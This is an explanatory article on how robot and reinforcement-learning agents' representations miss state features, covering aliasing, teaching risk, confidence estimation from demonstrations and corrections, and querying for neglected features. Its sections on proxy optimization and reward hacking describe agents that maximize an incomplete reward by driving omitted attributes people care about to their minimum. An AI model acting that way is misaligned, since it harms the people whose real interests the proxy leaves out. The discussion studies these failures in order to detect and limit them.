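# Finding the state features an agent's representation is missing

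## What it means for a representation to miss a feature

In robotics and machine learning, a *representation* is the description of a situation that an agent, such as a robot arm or a driverless car, uses to decide what to do. A representation misses a feature when it leaves out something that affects how people want the agent to act. The agent then cannot tell apart two situations that a person would treat differently, so it will do the wrong thing in at least one of them.

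A *state*, written s, is the full situation at a moment, including details the agent may not register. *Raw input* is what the agent's sensors provide, such as camera pixels, joint angles, and distances. A *feature* is a function that assigns a number to each state, such as the distance from a cup to a laptop. The representation φ maps each state to a list of such numbers, φ(s). In a neural network, φ(s) is instead a vector of internal activations produced by training.

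Engineers who write features by hand tend to include the obvious ones and miss others. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023), a dissertation on robots that learn from people, gives the example of a robot handing someone a cup of coffee. Almost any designer will think of moving efficiently and keeping the cup upright. Fewer will foresee that this user cares how near the arm comes to their face or whether the mug passes an expensive laptop, and what counts as "near" varies from person to person. Giving the learner all of the raw input would in principle keep every feature, but Bobu points out that the learner then needs a very large and varied set of examples and may rely on details that only happened to accompany the right behavior. Designers therefore compress the input, which discards some of the distinctions in it.

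### Aliased states

A representation φ *aliases* two different states s and s′ when φ(s) = φ(s′). A feature ψ that people care about is missing when it can't be computed from the representation, meaning that no function f satisfies ψ(s) = f(φ(s)) for all states. ψ then takes different values on at least one pair of aliased states.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, have long called this problem *perceptual aliasing*. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes two early responses. Whitehead and Ballard (1991) had the agent identify and avoid ambiguous states. Chrisman (1992) gave the agent a short-term memory, so that it could use recent observations to work out which state it was in.

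*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that learns to turn, stop and keep to the road in a driving simulator with no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the agent meets an ambulance and confidently keeps driving. Let s be a clear road and s′ the same road with an ambulance coming up behind, and suppose the agent's representation φ describes both identically, so that φ(s) = φ(s′). A person wants the car to drive on in s and pull over in s′, but the agent can't tell the two apart, so it must drive on with the same probability q in both.

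chance of error in s = 1 − q, chance of error in s′ = q

(1 − q) + q = 1, whatever the value of q

Training can change q and nothing else, so it can only move error from one scene to the other. If a share p of these scenes contains an ambulance, the average error is (1 − p)(1 − q) + pq, which never falls below the smaller of p and 1 − p. Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, writes the loss from such a pair as m · min(p, 1 − p), where m is how often the agent lands in either scene, and shows that randomizing between actions cannot beat it. (Huang presents this as a standard result about classification error, applied to one group of aliased states.)

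Suppose one scene in a thousand has an ambulance, and the representation can't distinguish those scenes from ones with a clear road. The rule with the fewest errors is to drive on every time. It is right 99.9% of the time, which looks excellent in a summary of test results, but every error involves an ambulance. More data of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of how often ambulances appear, but it wouldn't lower the minimum error rate. A heavier penalty doesn't solve the problem either. If blocking an ambulance counts as more than 999 times worse than stopping for nothing, the best rule is to pull over every time, even when the road is clear.

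In Huang's analysis, aliasing a group of states does harm only if no single action is best for all of them, so a car loses nothing by confusing a red house with a white one. This holds for one-off decisions, but in tasks with many steps, merging states because they share a best action can still prevent an agent from reaching the optimal policy. McCallum showed this in 1996 with an example that *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) revisits.

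Real driverless cars also have trouble with ambulances. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, wrote to developers in July 2026 that such cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognize or respond to flashing lights, flares and smoke. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, rejected the idea that these are rare "edge cases" and blamed an "inability to detect and appropriately respond". Detecting and responding are separate abilities that need different repairs, but NHTSA does not specify in the letter which one failed in which car.

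### Where the distinction gets lost

A representation can miss a feature because the agent's sensors don't record it. A laser range-finder records the shape of an ambulance but not the color of its lights, and a car without a microphone can't detect the siren. If the raw input is the same with and without the ambulance, further computation can't distinguish the two scenes, and the agent needs another sensor. Even without one, the agent may still learn where to be careful. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that an agent's errors correlate with features it does observe, such as a vehicle's size, and use that correlation to predict when it should ask for help.

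More often, the sensors capture the relevant information but the features leave it out. The flashing light is in the camera's pixels, but the features are lane position, speed and the gap to the car ahead, and none of them depends on the light. The remedy is to compute a new feature from the raw input the agent already has. Improving the rest of the system is no substitute, because any function of φ gives the same output for aliased states. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, stress that the choice of features limits what an agent can learn, whether the function on top of them is a weighted sum or a neural network.

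A feature can also be too narrow. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at MIT and New York University, distinguishes feature sets that are incomplete, that track irrelevant things, or that describe the right thing at the wrong level of abstraction. A robot with a feature for distance to the laptop may satisfy its owner for weeks and then carry water over a phone, because it is missing a feature that covers other electronics.

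Finally, the features may capture the distinction but the agent may not use it. Suppose the car computes its distance to the nearest emergency vehicle, but no ambulance ever appeared in its training examples, so it learned to give that distance no weight. The feature isn't missing, but to an observer the car behaves as if it were. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) identifies a statistical sign of this problem in people's demonstrations: a feature's value varies little from one demonstration to the next when the teacher attends to it, and more when they neglect it. The robot uses this signal to name the neglected features and ask for demonstrations that address them, so the remedy is more or better data.

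Neural networks also fail in this way, apparently often. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. When a model answered wrongly, they used *probes*, small models that read a given property out of a network's internal vectors, to check whether those vectors contained the visual evidence for the right answer. They estimate that the evidence was present but not successfully used in 84.4% of errors by the model LLaVA and 70.0% of errors by Qwen. Their conservative lower bounds, which allow for imperfect probes, are 77.5% and 61.0%.

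*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six models, on images where an alteration had little effect on the answer. The models' top-ranked output changed on only 2 to 11% of these images, while probes on their vision components distinguished altered from unaltered images with an accuracy 66 to 71 percentage points above that rate. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the gap somewhat overstates the probes' performance, but the vision components clearly contained information about the alterations.

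A wrong diagnosis wastes people's effort. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, an earlier paper with the same title as Bobu's dissertation, Bobu and Peng warn that a robot should distinguish a missing feature from a badly learned one, so that it does not start learning a new feature when it needs more data on an old one. The opposite mistake, collecting more data when the feature is missing, is at least as serious. As the ambulance calculation shows, a thousand more demonstrations will not help a car whose features do not register the ambulance.

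### Learning what a person wants

Much of the work on missing features comes from *reward learning*, in which an agent infers what a person wants from what the person does. The person may give a *demonstration* by performing the task while the agent observes, or a *correction*, such as pushing a robot's arm off its course. Imitation is a simpler method that copies the person's actions directly. Bobu notes that trying to capture the reason for the actions tends to carry over better to new situations, but requires assuming some model of how people behave.

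The usual *reward model* is a weighted sum of features. For a trajectory τ, a sequence of states, the reward is

R(τ) = θ · φ(τ),

where φ(τ) adds up the features of the states along the way and the weights θ express how much the person cares about each. The agent knows φ and has to estimate θ.

People are not perfectly consistent, so researchers add a model of noisy choice, the *Boltzmann model*. It gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(βR(τ)), so the person is more likely to pick a trajectory with a higher reward but sometimes picks a worse one. The number β sets how reliable the choice is. If the rewards of two options differ by 1, the person picks at random when β = 0, chooses the better option 73% of the time when β = 1, and does so more than 99% of the time when β = 5. As β grows without limit, the chance of choosing the worse option approaches zero. With this model,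 the agent can use Bayes' rule to raise its belief in weights that make the observed behavior likely.

All of this assumes that some θ describes the person's wishes. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) considers a user who pushes a robot's arm down because they want cups kept close to the table, when the robot has no feature for height above the table. Standard methods choose whichever available weights best explain the push, without checking whether any explain it well, so the robot adjusts its weights on other features. In an example from Bobu's dissertation, a robot with no feature for personal space may interpret a push away from the user's body as a preference about the mug's angle, and spill the coffee.

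The same failure appears in the formula. Two paths that differ only in height above the table have identical features, so the model gives them the same reward for every θ and therefore equal probability. If the user chooses the lower path all ten times, the model gives that a probability of 1 in 1,024, and no setting of θ or β raises it. When the path the user prefers is also slightly worse on the known features, a low β fits the behavior best. Bobu, Bajcsy and their co-authors therefore estimate β together with θ and treat it as a *confidence parameter*, a measure of how well the known features explain what the person did.

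### Who supplies the missing distinction, and at what cost

An agent cannot discover from φ alone what φ omits. It needs an *oracle*, a source of feedback that has access to the distinctions the agent lacks. The oracle is usually a person, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues also allow for another machine with complementary sensors, and they simulated the oracle in their experiments. The oracle can judge whether the agent's action was acceptable in a given real situation, or demonstrate what to do.

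Either kind of help takes people's time, so it is limited by a *query budget*, the number of labels, demonstrations, corrections or comparisons that people can be asked for. Asking people to rate a feature numerically in each state requires many answers, and people are unreliable at it, as Bobu, Wiggert and their co-authors observe. Choosing the better of two trajectories is much easier. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) aimed such comparisons at the features that earlier teaching had neglected, and in simulation recovered the person's reward up to 30.8% better than a standard method when questions were few. However, their method starts from a list of candidate features, and comparisons cannot set the weight of a feature that is not on the list.

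Because so few questions can be asked, the order of the work matters. It makes sense to estimate the stakes first, since an omission that does little harm does not justify much of anyone's time. The next step is to notice that something is missing, typically because the known features explain a person's input badly. The third is to find where the information is lost (at the sensors, in the features or in how the features are used) and which states are affected. A state, as the agent represents it, is a *blind spot* if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that the agent sees as that state. It is then worth asking people about the missing distinction and teaching the agent a feature that captures it, for instance with a *feature trace*, a sequence of states along which the feature steadily decreases. The last step is to check that, in situations nobody taught,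 the new feature separates the aliased states (those that looked the same to the agent) and the agent now acts differently in them.

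## Estimating how much harm a missing feature can do

The harm from a missing feature depends on how much people care about it and how much the agent's behavior can change it. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) combines the two in a bound on how badly a learner can do if it copies a teacher faithfully but describes the world with the wrong features.

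The reward is again a weighted sum, R(s) = w\* · φ(s), where the weight vector w\* has length 1. But φ(s) is now the full list of features the teacher cares about, not the agent's representation. The learner sees Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix. In the simplest case A deletes some features, but it can also blend them, so that the learner sees, for example, only the sum of two distances.

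A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions. Let μ(π) be the expected total of each feature over time under π, with later steps counting for less. The policy's true value is w\* · μ(π). Like several standard reward-learning methods, the learner looks for a policy whose totals, as the learner observes them, match the teacher's, so that Aμ(π_L) is close to Aμ(π_T).

### Teaching risk

Some changes in the features make no difference to what the learner sees. These are the vectors v with Av = 0, and together they form the *kernel* of A. The *teaching risk* is the most reward that a hidden change of length 1 can carry:

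ρ(A; w\*) = the maximum of w\* · v over all v in the kernel of A with length at most 1

The risk ρ equals the length of the projection of w\* onto the kernel. It measures how much of what the person wants lies in directions the learner can't see, and ranges from 0, when the learner sees everything that matters, to 1, when it sees nothing that matters. When A only deletes features, ρ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the deleted ones, so it falls slowly as the learner gains features. A learner whose features account for half of the squared weight still has a risk of 0.71, and to reach 0.1 they must account for 99%.

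Theorem 1 of the paper turns this number into a limit on lost reward. Suppose the learner matches the teacher's totals, as it sees them, to within ε. Then

|true value of π_T − true value of π_L| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w\*) · D

where D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a change with no hidden part. The proof splits the difference between the two policies into a visible and a hidden part. The visible part has length less than ε/σ(A), and since w\* has length 1, it can't cost more than that. The hidden part is no longer than D and costs at most ρ per unit of length. More demonstrations and better training shrink only the first term, while the second stays the same until someone changes what the learner can see.

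### A row of five cells

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that starts in a random cell of a five-cell row and must move left or right at every step. Each cell is a separate feature, equal to 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. From left to right, the weights are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Their squares add up to 2.5, which gives these risks:

| Cells the learner sees | Teaching risk |
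|---|---|
| Middle | √(2.5/2.5) = 1 |
| Middle and rightmost | √(1.5/2.5) ≈ 0.77 |
| Middle, rightmost and leftmost | √(0.5/2.5) ≈ 0.45 |

The best policy heads right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5, where it averages 0.75 per step (before scaling the weights). The worst policy is its mirror image, which heads left, alternates between cells 1 and 2, and averages −0.75. From a random start, both policies pass through the middle cell equally often and equally soon, so a learner that sees only that cell can't tell them apart. It could adopt the worst policy even after studying perfect demonstrations of the best one.

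A teacher who knows about the problem can limit the damage by demonstrating a mediocre policy. If the teacher goes to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4, the average is 0.25 per step. The only other deterministic policy that looks the same to the learner alternates between cells 2 and 3, for an average of −0.25. The learner may still guess wrong, but it loses much less.

Teaching risk describes the worst case, and the actual loss can be far smaller. A learner that sees the middle and rightmost cells has a teaching risk of 0.77 but would copy the best policy exactly, because no other policy reaches the rightmost cell as early and as often.

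### Whether the learner could notice

If a feature is missing, the truly optimal policy may look suboptimal to the learner. According to Proposition 1, this happens whenever the teaching risk is above zero, under every reward the learner can express except a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equal.

We can see why by picturing the feature totals of all possible policies as a solid body. The best policy lies on its surface, at a point where w\* points straight outward. The learner sees only the body's shadow. If part of w\* is hidden, that point falls inside the shadow rather than on its edge, so for any reward the learner considers, some other policy looks better.

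The argument assumes that the body has an interior and a smooth surface. A finite gridworld breaks this assumption because its feature totals form a shape with flat faces and corners, and a corner can be the best point for many different weights. In the five-cell row, the learner that sees the middle and rightmost cells can express the reward "1 in the rightmost cell, 0 elsewhere". The truly best policy is also best under that reward, so this learner finds no misfit even though its risk is 0.77.

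Theorem 2 limits the misfit from above. For some reward that the learner can express, with weights of length 1, the truly optimal policy falls short of the apparent best by at most

D · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. If A only deletes features, ‖A‖ is 1, and the limit is about a tenth of D at a risk of 0.1 and half of D at a risk of 0.45. A small risk therefore leaves little for a detector such as the confidence parameter to find. The converse doesn't hold, since the gridworld learner fits the teacher's behavior perfectly at high risk.

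### Choosing which feature to teach

Teaching risk can also guide repairs. Haug and colleagues propose an algorithm, TRGreedy, for a teacher with a fixed list of teachable features, such as sensors an engineer could install. (If the teacher could convey any feature, w\* · φ(s) would remove all the risk in one step, but conveying it amounts to telling the learner the true reward.) In each round, the teacher adds the feature that lowers teaching risk most, and the learner trains again on the demonstrations as it now sees them. The rounds stop once the learner's true performance is close enough to the teacher's or the feature budget runs out.

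The authors tested the idea on 20-by-20 grids divided into 2-by-2 blocks, with one feature for each of the 100 blocks. For every representation size from 1 to 100, they drew five random matrices A and trained each learner on an optimal policy. They did this for discount factors of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, where a higher factor gives later rewards more weight. Performance varied less from learner to learner as teaching risk fell. Many learners with a fairly high risk also did well, so the bound in Theorem 1 is usually pessimistic. High-risk learners did best at the highest discount factor, probably because an agent that can wait for its reward needs to know about only one good location, even a distant one.

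To compare ways of choosing features, Haug and colleagues ran 100 experiments with 70 randomly generated teachable features each. TRGreedy did significantly better than choosing at random. It did slightly worse than PerfGreedy, which simulates the learner's training with every remaining feature and picks the one that gives the best performance. But PerfGreedy takes much longer to run, and the teacher has to know the learner's training algorithm. In another 100 runs, on 10-by-10 grids with a few valuable blocks and a few harmful ones, TRGreedy usually began by teaching one of those blocks.

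All of this assumes a teacher who knows both the true weights and the learner's representation. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper (2018) asked how anyone would compute the risk in practice, since people use reward learning when they don't know the weights. Another pointed out that the theory and experiments cover only linear features.

A designer can still use the formula with guessed weights. Suppose a coffee-carrying robot has features for speed and for keeping the cup upright, but none for staying clear of a laptop. If the owner's weights on the three are 2, 3 and 1, the risk of leaving out the laptop is 1/√14, or about 0.27. If the owner cares about the laptop as much as the cup, its weight is also 3 and the risk is 3/√22, or about 0.64. The features need comparable scales, because measuring a distance in centimeters instead of meters changes its weight. A designer can make this estimate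 only for an omission that someone already suspects.

### When the agent maximizes an incomplete reward

Teaching risk applies to a learner that imitates. An agent that maximizes an incomplete reward can do more damage, because it gains by trading away whatever the reward omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with people who care about L attributes of the world and always want more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The agent maximizes a *proxy*, which stands in for the person's true utility but depends on only some of the attributes.

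They first show that if the agent's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that its objective includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can total at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose these two start at 2, the other two start at about 6.8, and nothing can fall below zero. The true total is then 17.6. If the agent raises revenue and engagement together, the true total climbs to 20, where all four attributes equal 5, and then drops to 14.1 as diversity and well-being fall to zero. The proxy rises the whole way,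 from 4 to 14.1, so it doesn't show when the true total starts to fall.

The main theorem requires that for every utility level u, the set of states that are within the resource limit and have utility of at least u is *compact*. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition if each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses, and the gain eventually approaches zero. When the sets are compact, the theorem applies to any utility level, however low, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits. If that attribute's minimum is low enough, fully optimizing the proxy leaves the person at or below the chosen level. This guarantee of unlimited harm holds only if the sets are compact.

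In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) objects that the result depends heavily on those minimum values. In one example, utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, neither attribute can go below zero, and the proxy is x alone. Optimization always ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. The utility of a person who started with 3 of each falls from 6 to about 4.25, but a person who started with 2 of each gains slightly. Neth also points out that compactness rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although maximizing a proxy can clearly do harm under those functions too.

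One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to have the agent hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in true utility. This works only if the agent can register those attributes. In their model the attributes are missing from the reward, but if they are missing from the agent's representation, the agent can't tell whether it is changing them. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) added that holding things constant may itself be undesirable, because an agent told to keep a growing tree at the same height would have to keep cutting it.

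The other remedy is for a person to revise the proxy as the world changes. At each revision, the proxy should contain the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the most utility gained per unit of resource. In the recommendation example, the sensitivities start at 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two, and all reach 0.1 when the total is 20. Stopping the agent there would give the best possible outcome. The guarantee requires that the agent changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revisions, and that it lowers omitted attributes only to raise the ones in the proxy. Without the second assumption, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the agent off at once. Combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state if utility is concave and the resource limit is convex. However, as the same reviewer noted, finding the most sensitive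 attributes requires the true utility function, and anyone who had that could give it to the agent.

### When an omission is harmless

A missing feature does no harm if its total can always be worked out from the totals of the features the agent has. In the five-cell row, a learner that sees every cell but the rightmost has a teaching risk of 0.63, but it will still do as well as the teacher if it matches the teacher's totals for the four cells it sees. The learner is always in some cell, so the time it spends in those four determines the time it spends in the fifth.

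The proxy may also happen to have the same optimum as true utility. In another of Neth's examples, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Putting everything into y maximizes both, whatever the minimum values are.

Small omissions are often safe, though less reliably than one might expect. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. They describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Leaving only the kitchen out of the reward does not make it hackable. If the reward covers only the attic, however, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are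 acceptable if, taken together, they matter less than any single thing the reward includes.

The rule is only approximate. Suppose the rooms are worth 2, 3 and 1.5, and the reward leaves out the last. The robot then prefers cleaning the second room alone (worth 3) to cleaning the other two (worth 2 by the proxy but 3.5 to the owner). Even in the safe case with three equal rooms, the proxy can misrank policies that act randomly. If it omits the kitchen, a 10% chance of cleaning the attic earns a higher expected reward than cleaning the kitchen for certain. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Their definition is strict, since a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if the agent would never choose between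 them.

Limits on what the agent can do also help. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with a poorly specified reward can still improve on current performance if its capabilities are sufficiently constrained.

Adding the missing feature doesn't remove the danger if its weight is wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that include every attribute people care about but trade them off differently. In one example, an agent running a restaurant values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If it puts too much weight on meals, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely. They prove that for any outcome where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome people value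 no more than that one. The theorem doesn't show how often training would produce such a proxy.

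## Noticing that the known features do not explain a person's input

A robot can measure how well the features it knows explain what a person does, even though it can't list the features it lacks. Most reward-learning methods skip this check. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2018) proposed a test for physical corrections. If a push is an inefficient way to change the features the robot knows, the person probably meant to change something else. Bobu et al. (2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations. Both versions rely on a confidence parameter, β.

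### Estimating confidence from demonstrations

The robot starts with a set of possible weight vectors θ and a set of possible values of β, and gives every pair a probability. After each demonstration τ, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

new belief in (θ, β) ∝ old belief in (θ, β) × P(τ | θ, β)

Here P(τ | θ, β) is the Boltzmann model, which divides exp(β θ · φ(τ)) by the sum of the same expression over every trajectory the person could have chosen. Each θ must have length 1 because the model depends only on the product βθ. Otherwise, halving θ and doubling β would give the same probabilities, and the size of β would be meaningless.

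For a given θ, the best-fitting β makes the model's average reward match the average reward of the demonstrations. Suppose only three paths are possible, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 under some θ. If the person always takes the third path, the best β is the highest one available. If they take the third path three times and the second path once, it is about 1.5. If they always take the second path, whose reward equals the average of the three, the best β is 0, which means this θ explains their choices no better than random choice would.

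A missing feature can make demonstrations look random under every weight vector θ, and the robot's belief then shifts to the lowest values of β. At β = 0, every θ predicts the same behavior, so the demonstration doesn't change the robot's estimate of θ.

Summing over every possible trajectory isn't feasible, so Bobu and colleagues used a sample of 1,500, each the best path for some randomly chosen weights. They considered 19 weight vectors θ and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. The robot can report a possible missing feature if, for every θ, the most probable β is below a threshold ε. Only relative values of β matter, so they suggest setting ε by running the method on a few simulated trajectories.

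They tested the method on demonstrations by 12 people, who guided a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop on the way. The instructions varied, but the robot always had the same three features: efficiency of motion, distance to the table, and distance to the laptop.

When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. The other two passed too close to the laptop. Combining all 12 lowered the most probable β to about 1, from 100 for a single good demonstration, but made the robot more certain of the right weights.

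When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, something the robot had no feature for, no weight vector was much more probable than the others, and β was low. Combining the 12 demonstrations shifted even more of the probability to the lowest values of β.

The result was less clear when people followed the same instruction from a different starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. Other paths did not avoid the laptop and led to low confidence. All 12 paths together also led to low confidence, though they slightly favored the laptop explanation.

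Finally, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot did have a feature for. That feature adds up the distance to the table at every point of the path, so the best path drops to the table at once and then stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy and left several weight vectors plausible, but with all 12 demonstrations together, the robot identified the right one with reasonably high confidence.

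The method can also miss a preference entirely. If several paths are equally good on the known features and the user picks the one farthest from their body, the known features seem to explain the choice perfectly and β is high.

### Estimating confidence from a push

A push can expose this kind of preference because it takes effort. When someone pushes the arm, the robot calculates how the push bends the rest of its planned path and how the bent path changes the totals of its known features. It assumes that the person first decides what those totals should be and then tries to reach them with as little force as possible. Let u be the actual push and u\* the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the known features. After an approximation, the probability of the actual push is proportional to

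β^(k/2) · exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ is the weight the model puts on effort. The β that makes this probability largest is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

so β is inversely proportional to the wasted effort. As an example, take a robot whose only feature is height above the table. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat pushes as forces in three-dimensional space (k = 3) instead of turning forces on the robot's joints, set λ = 1, and assume that only the downward part of a push changes the height.

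| Push | ‖u‖² | ‖u\*‖² | Difference | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units down, 0.5 sideways | 4.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 2 units down, 3 sideways | 13 | 4 | 9 | 0.17 |

Both pushes lower the arm by the same amount, so a standard method would learn from either one to carry cups closer to the table. But confidence in that explanation is 36 times lower for the second push, which may have been an attempt to move the arm away from the person. A push of 3 units directly sideways would also have a β of 0.17, because it doesn't change the height, so the smallest equivalent push is no push.

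The formula measures wasted effort in absolute terms. Doubling the strength of the first push in the same direction raises the difference to 1 and lowers β to 1.5, so a forceful person's input seems harder to explain than that of a gentle person with the same aim.

### Deciding when confidence is low

For pushes, the researchers set the dividing line with labeled examples. They told people which feature to correct, so they knew whether the robot had that feature. They then fitted one distribution to the β values from pushes that the known features could explain and another to the β values from pushes that those features couldn't explain. People often change several features by accident, so the robot calculates β separately for each known feature and compares each value with that feature's pair of distributions.

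When a new push arrives, Bayes' rule gives the probability w that the known features explain it. The robot then updates its weights by

new θ = old θ + α · w · (feature totals of the bent path − feature totals of the planned path)

where α sets the speed of learning. Standard methods always use w = 1. With w = 0, the robot leaves its weights alone.

The choice of λ doesn't matter as long as it is the same during calibration and use. The robot also has to assume how widely the feature totals scatter after a push that its features don't explain. If the assumed scatter is far too wide or far too narrow, the robot learns from every push as though its features explained them all. Bobu and colleagues had no automatic way to set this value. In their later work on teaching features, the robot asks for a new feature when β falls below a simple cutoff.

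### Tests with corrections

The labeled pushes came from 12 more people. Each tried to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle, and pushed only once per run while the robot followed a fixed path. The researchers then recalculated β with different sets of known features, so that the features could explain a given push in one analysis but not in another. Values of β were significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017) and close to zero when it didn't. This difference in averages does not measure how often the robot would misjudge a single push.

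Even the unexplained pushes noticeably changed the known features, so a robot that learned from every push would pick up preferences nobody had expressed.

In a separate study, 12 first-time users corrected a robot that was learning as it moved. In two tasks, the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant worked with two versions of the robot, one with a fixed β and one that estimated β. They saw the faulty and desired paths, practiced once, and then completed two recorded rounds.

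When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β significantly reduced the difference between the features of its actual path and those of the ideal path (p = 0.001). The weights also wandered less during learning. When the robot had the feature, the versions with and without the β estimate did equally well (p = 0.9991). In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning from the version that estimated β, but their ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly.

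The only benefit, therefore, is that the robot avoids learning false lessons. A robot without a feature for the cup's angle still can't learn to hold the cup upright. A low β also doesn't identify the missing feature, and the 2018 paper warns that one correction is very little evidence given how many features could be missing.

### Noise and flexible models

A low β can mean that a feature is missing, that the person was clumsy, or that the Boltzmann model poorly describes how people choose. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a missing feature from a wrong model of human behavior. For example, the people who lowered the cup gradually were doing what they intended, and the robot had the right feature, but their idea of staying close to the table differed from the formula.

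The opposite error, failing to notice a missing feature, is more worrying because the robot then confidently learns something false. Adding features, or replacing the weighted sum with a neural network, gives the robot more ways to explain any single input. Some will fit by chance, so a more flexible model can fit the input even when it still lacks the feature that explains it.

The paper's reply is that many varied inputs will eventually expose the problem, because no single hypothesis will fit them all, even though each input may fit some hypothesis. The demonstrations from the second starting position partly support this. A path that avoided both the body and the laptop seemed intended to avoid the laptop, but the robot's confidence fell once it also considered paths that ignored the laptop.

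However, extra inputs help only if they separate the features that coincided in the earlier ones. If every demonstration that avoids the person also avoids the laptop, more of them will make the robot more confident in the wrong explanation. Sometimes no good demonstration will separate the features, as with the learner in the five-cell row, which found no misfit despite its high teaching risk. The experiments also used only a few features and simple carrying tasks, so they don't show how many inputs a larger model would need. Bobu and colleagues leave open how a robot should ask for inputs that are varied enough.

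### When the teacher neglected a known feature

A robot can have the right feature and still learn the wrong weight for it because the teacher paid that feature too little attention. Someone busy keeping a cup upright may move past a laptop at many different distances, even though they care about the laptop. The robot may conclude from these demonstrations that the laptop doesn't matter. Confidence estimation does little to catch this error, because a weight of zero on the laptop can explain the demonstrations well and give a high β.

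Merker and colleagues address this problem with a method called *Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying*, or ASQ. They replace the single β with a separate value for each feature:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

Each βᵢ describes how consistently the teacher attended to feature i, and θᵢ describes how much the teacher cares about it. Because only their product affects behavior, a teacher who cares about the laptop but ignored it (βᵢ = 0) and a teacher who is indifferent to it (θᵢ = 0) produce the same demonstrations, and the robot has to ask which is true.

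ASQ decides what to ask about by looking for features that vary widely between demonstrations, which suggests that the teacher neglected them. But a large variation for one feature may be normal for another, so the method needs reference distributions. Merker and colleagues built these by simulating teachers who, between them, attended to every possible subset of the features. Each simulated teacher gave 20 demonstrations. For each teacher, they drew 10 of the 20 and calculated the variance of every feature, repeating this 500 times. This produced one distribution of variances for when teachers attended to a feature and another for when they ignored it.

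The robot then considers every possible set of neglected features. For each set, it multiplies the probabilities of the observed variances, using the "ignored" distribution for features in the set and the "attended" distribution for the rest. Multiplying treats the variances as independent, although real features are often correlated. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight.

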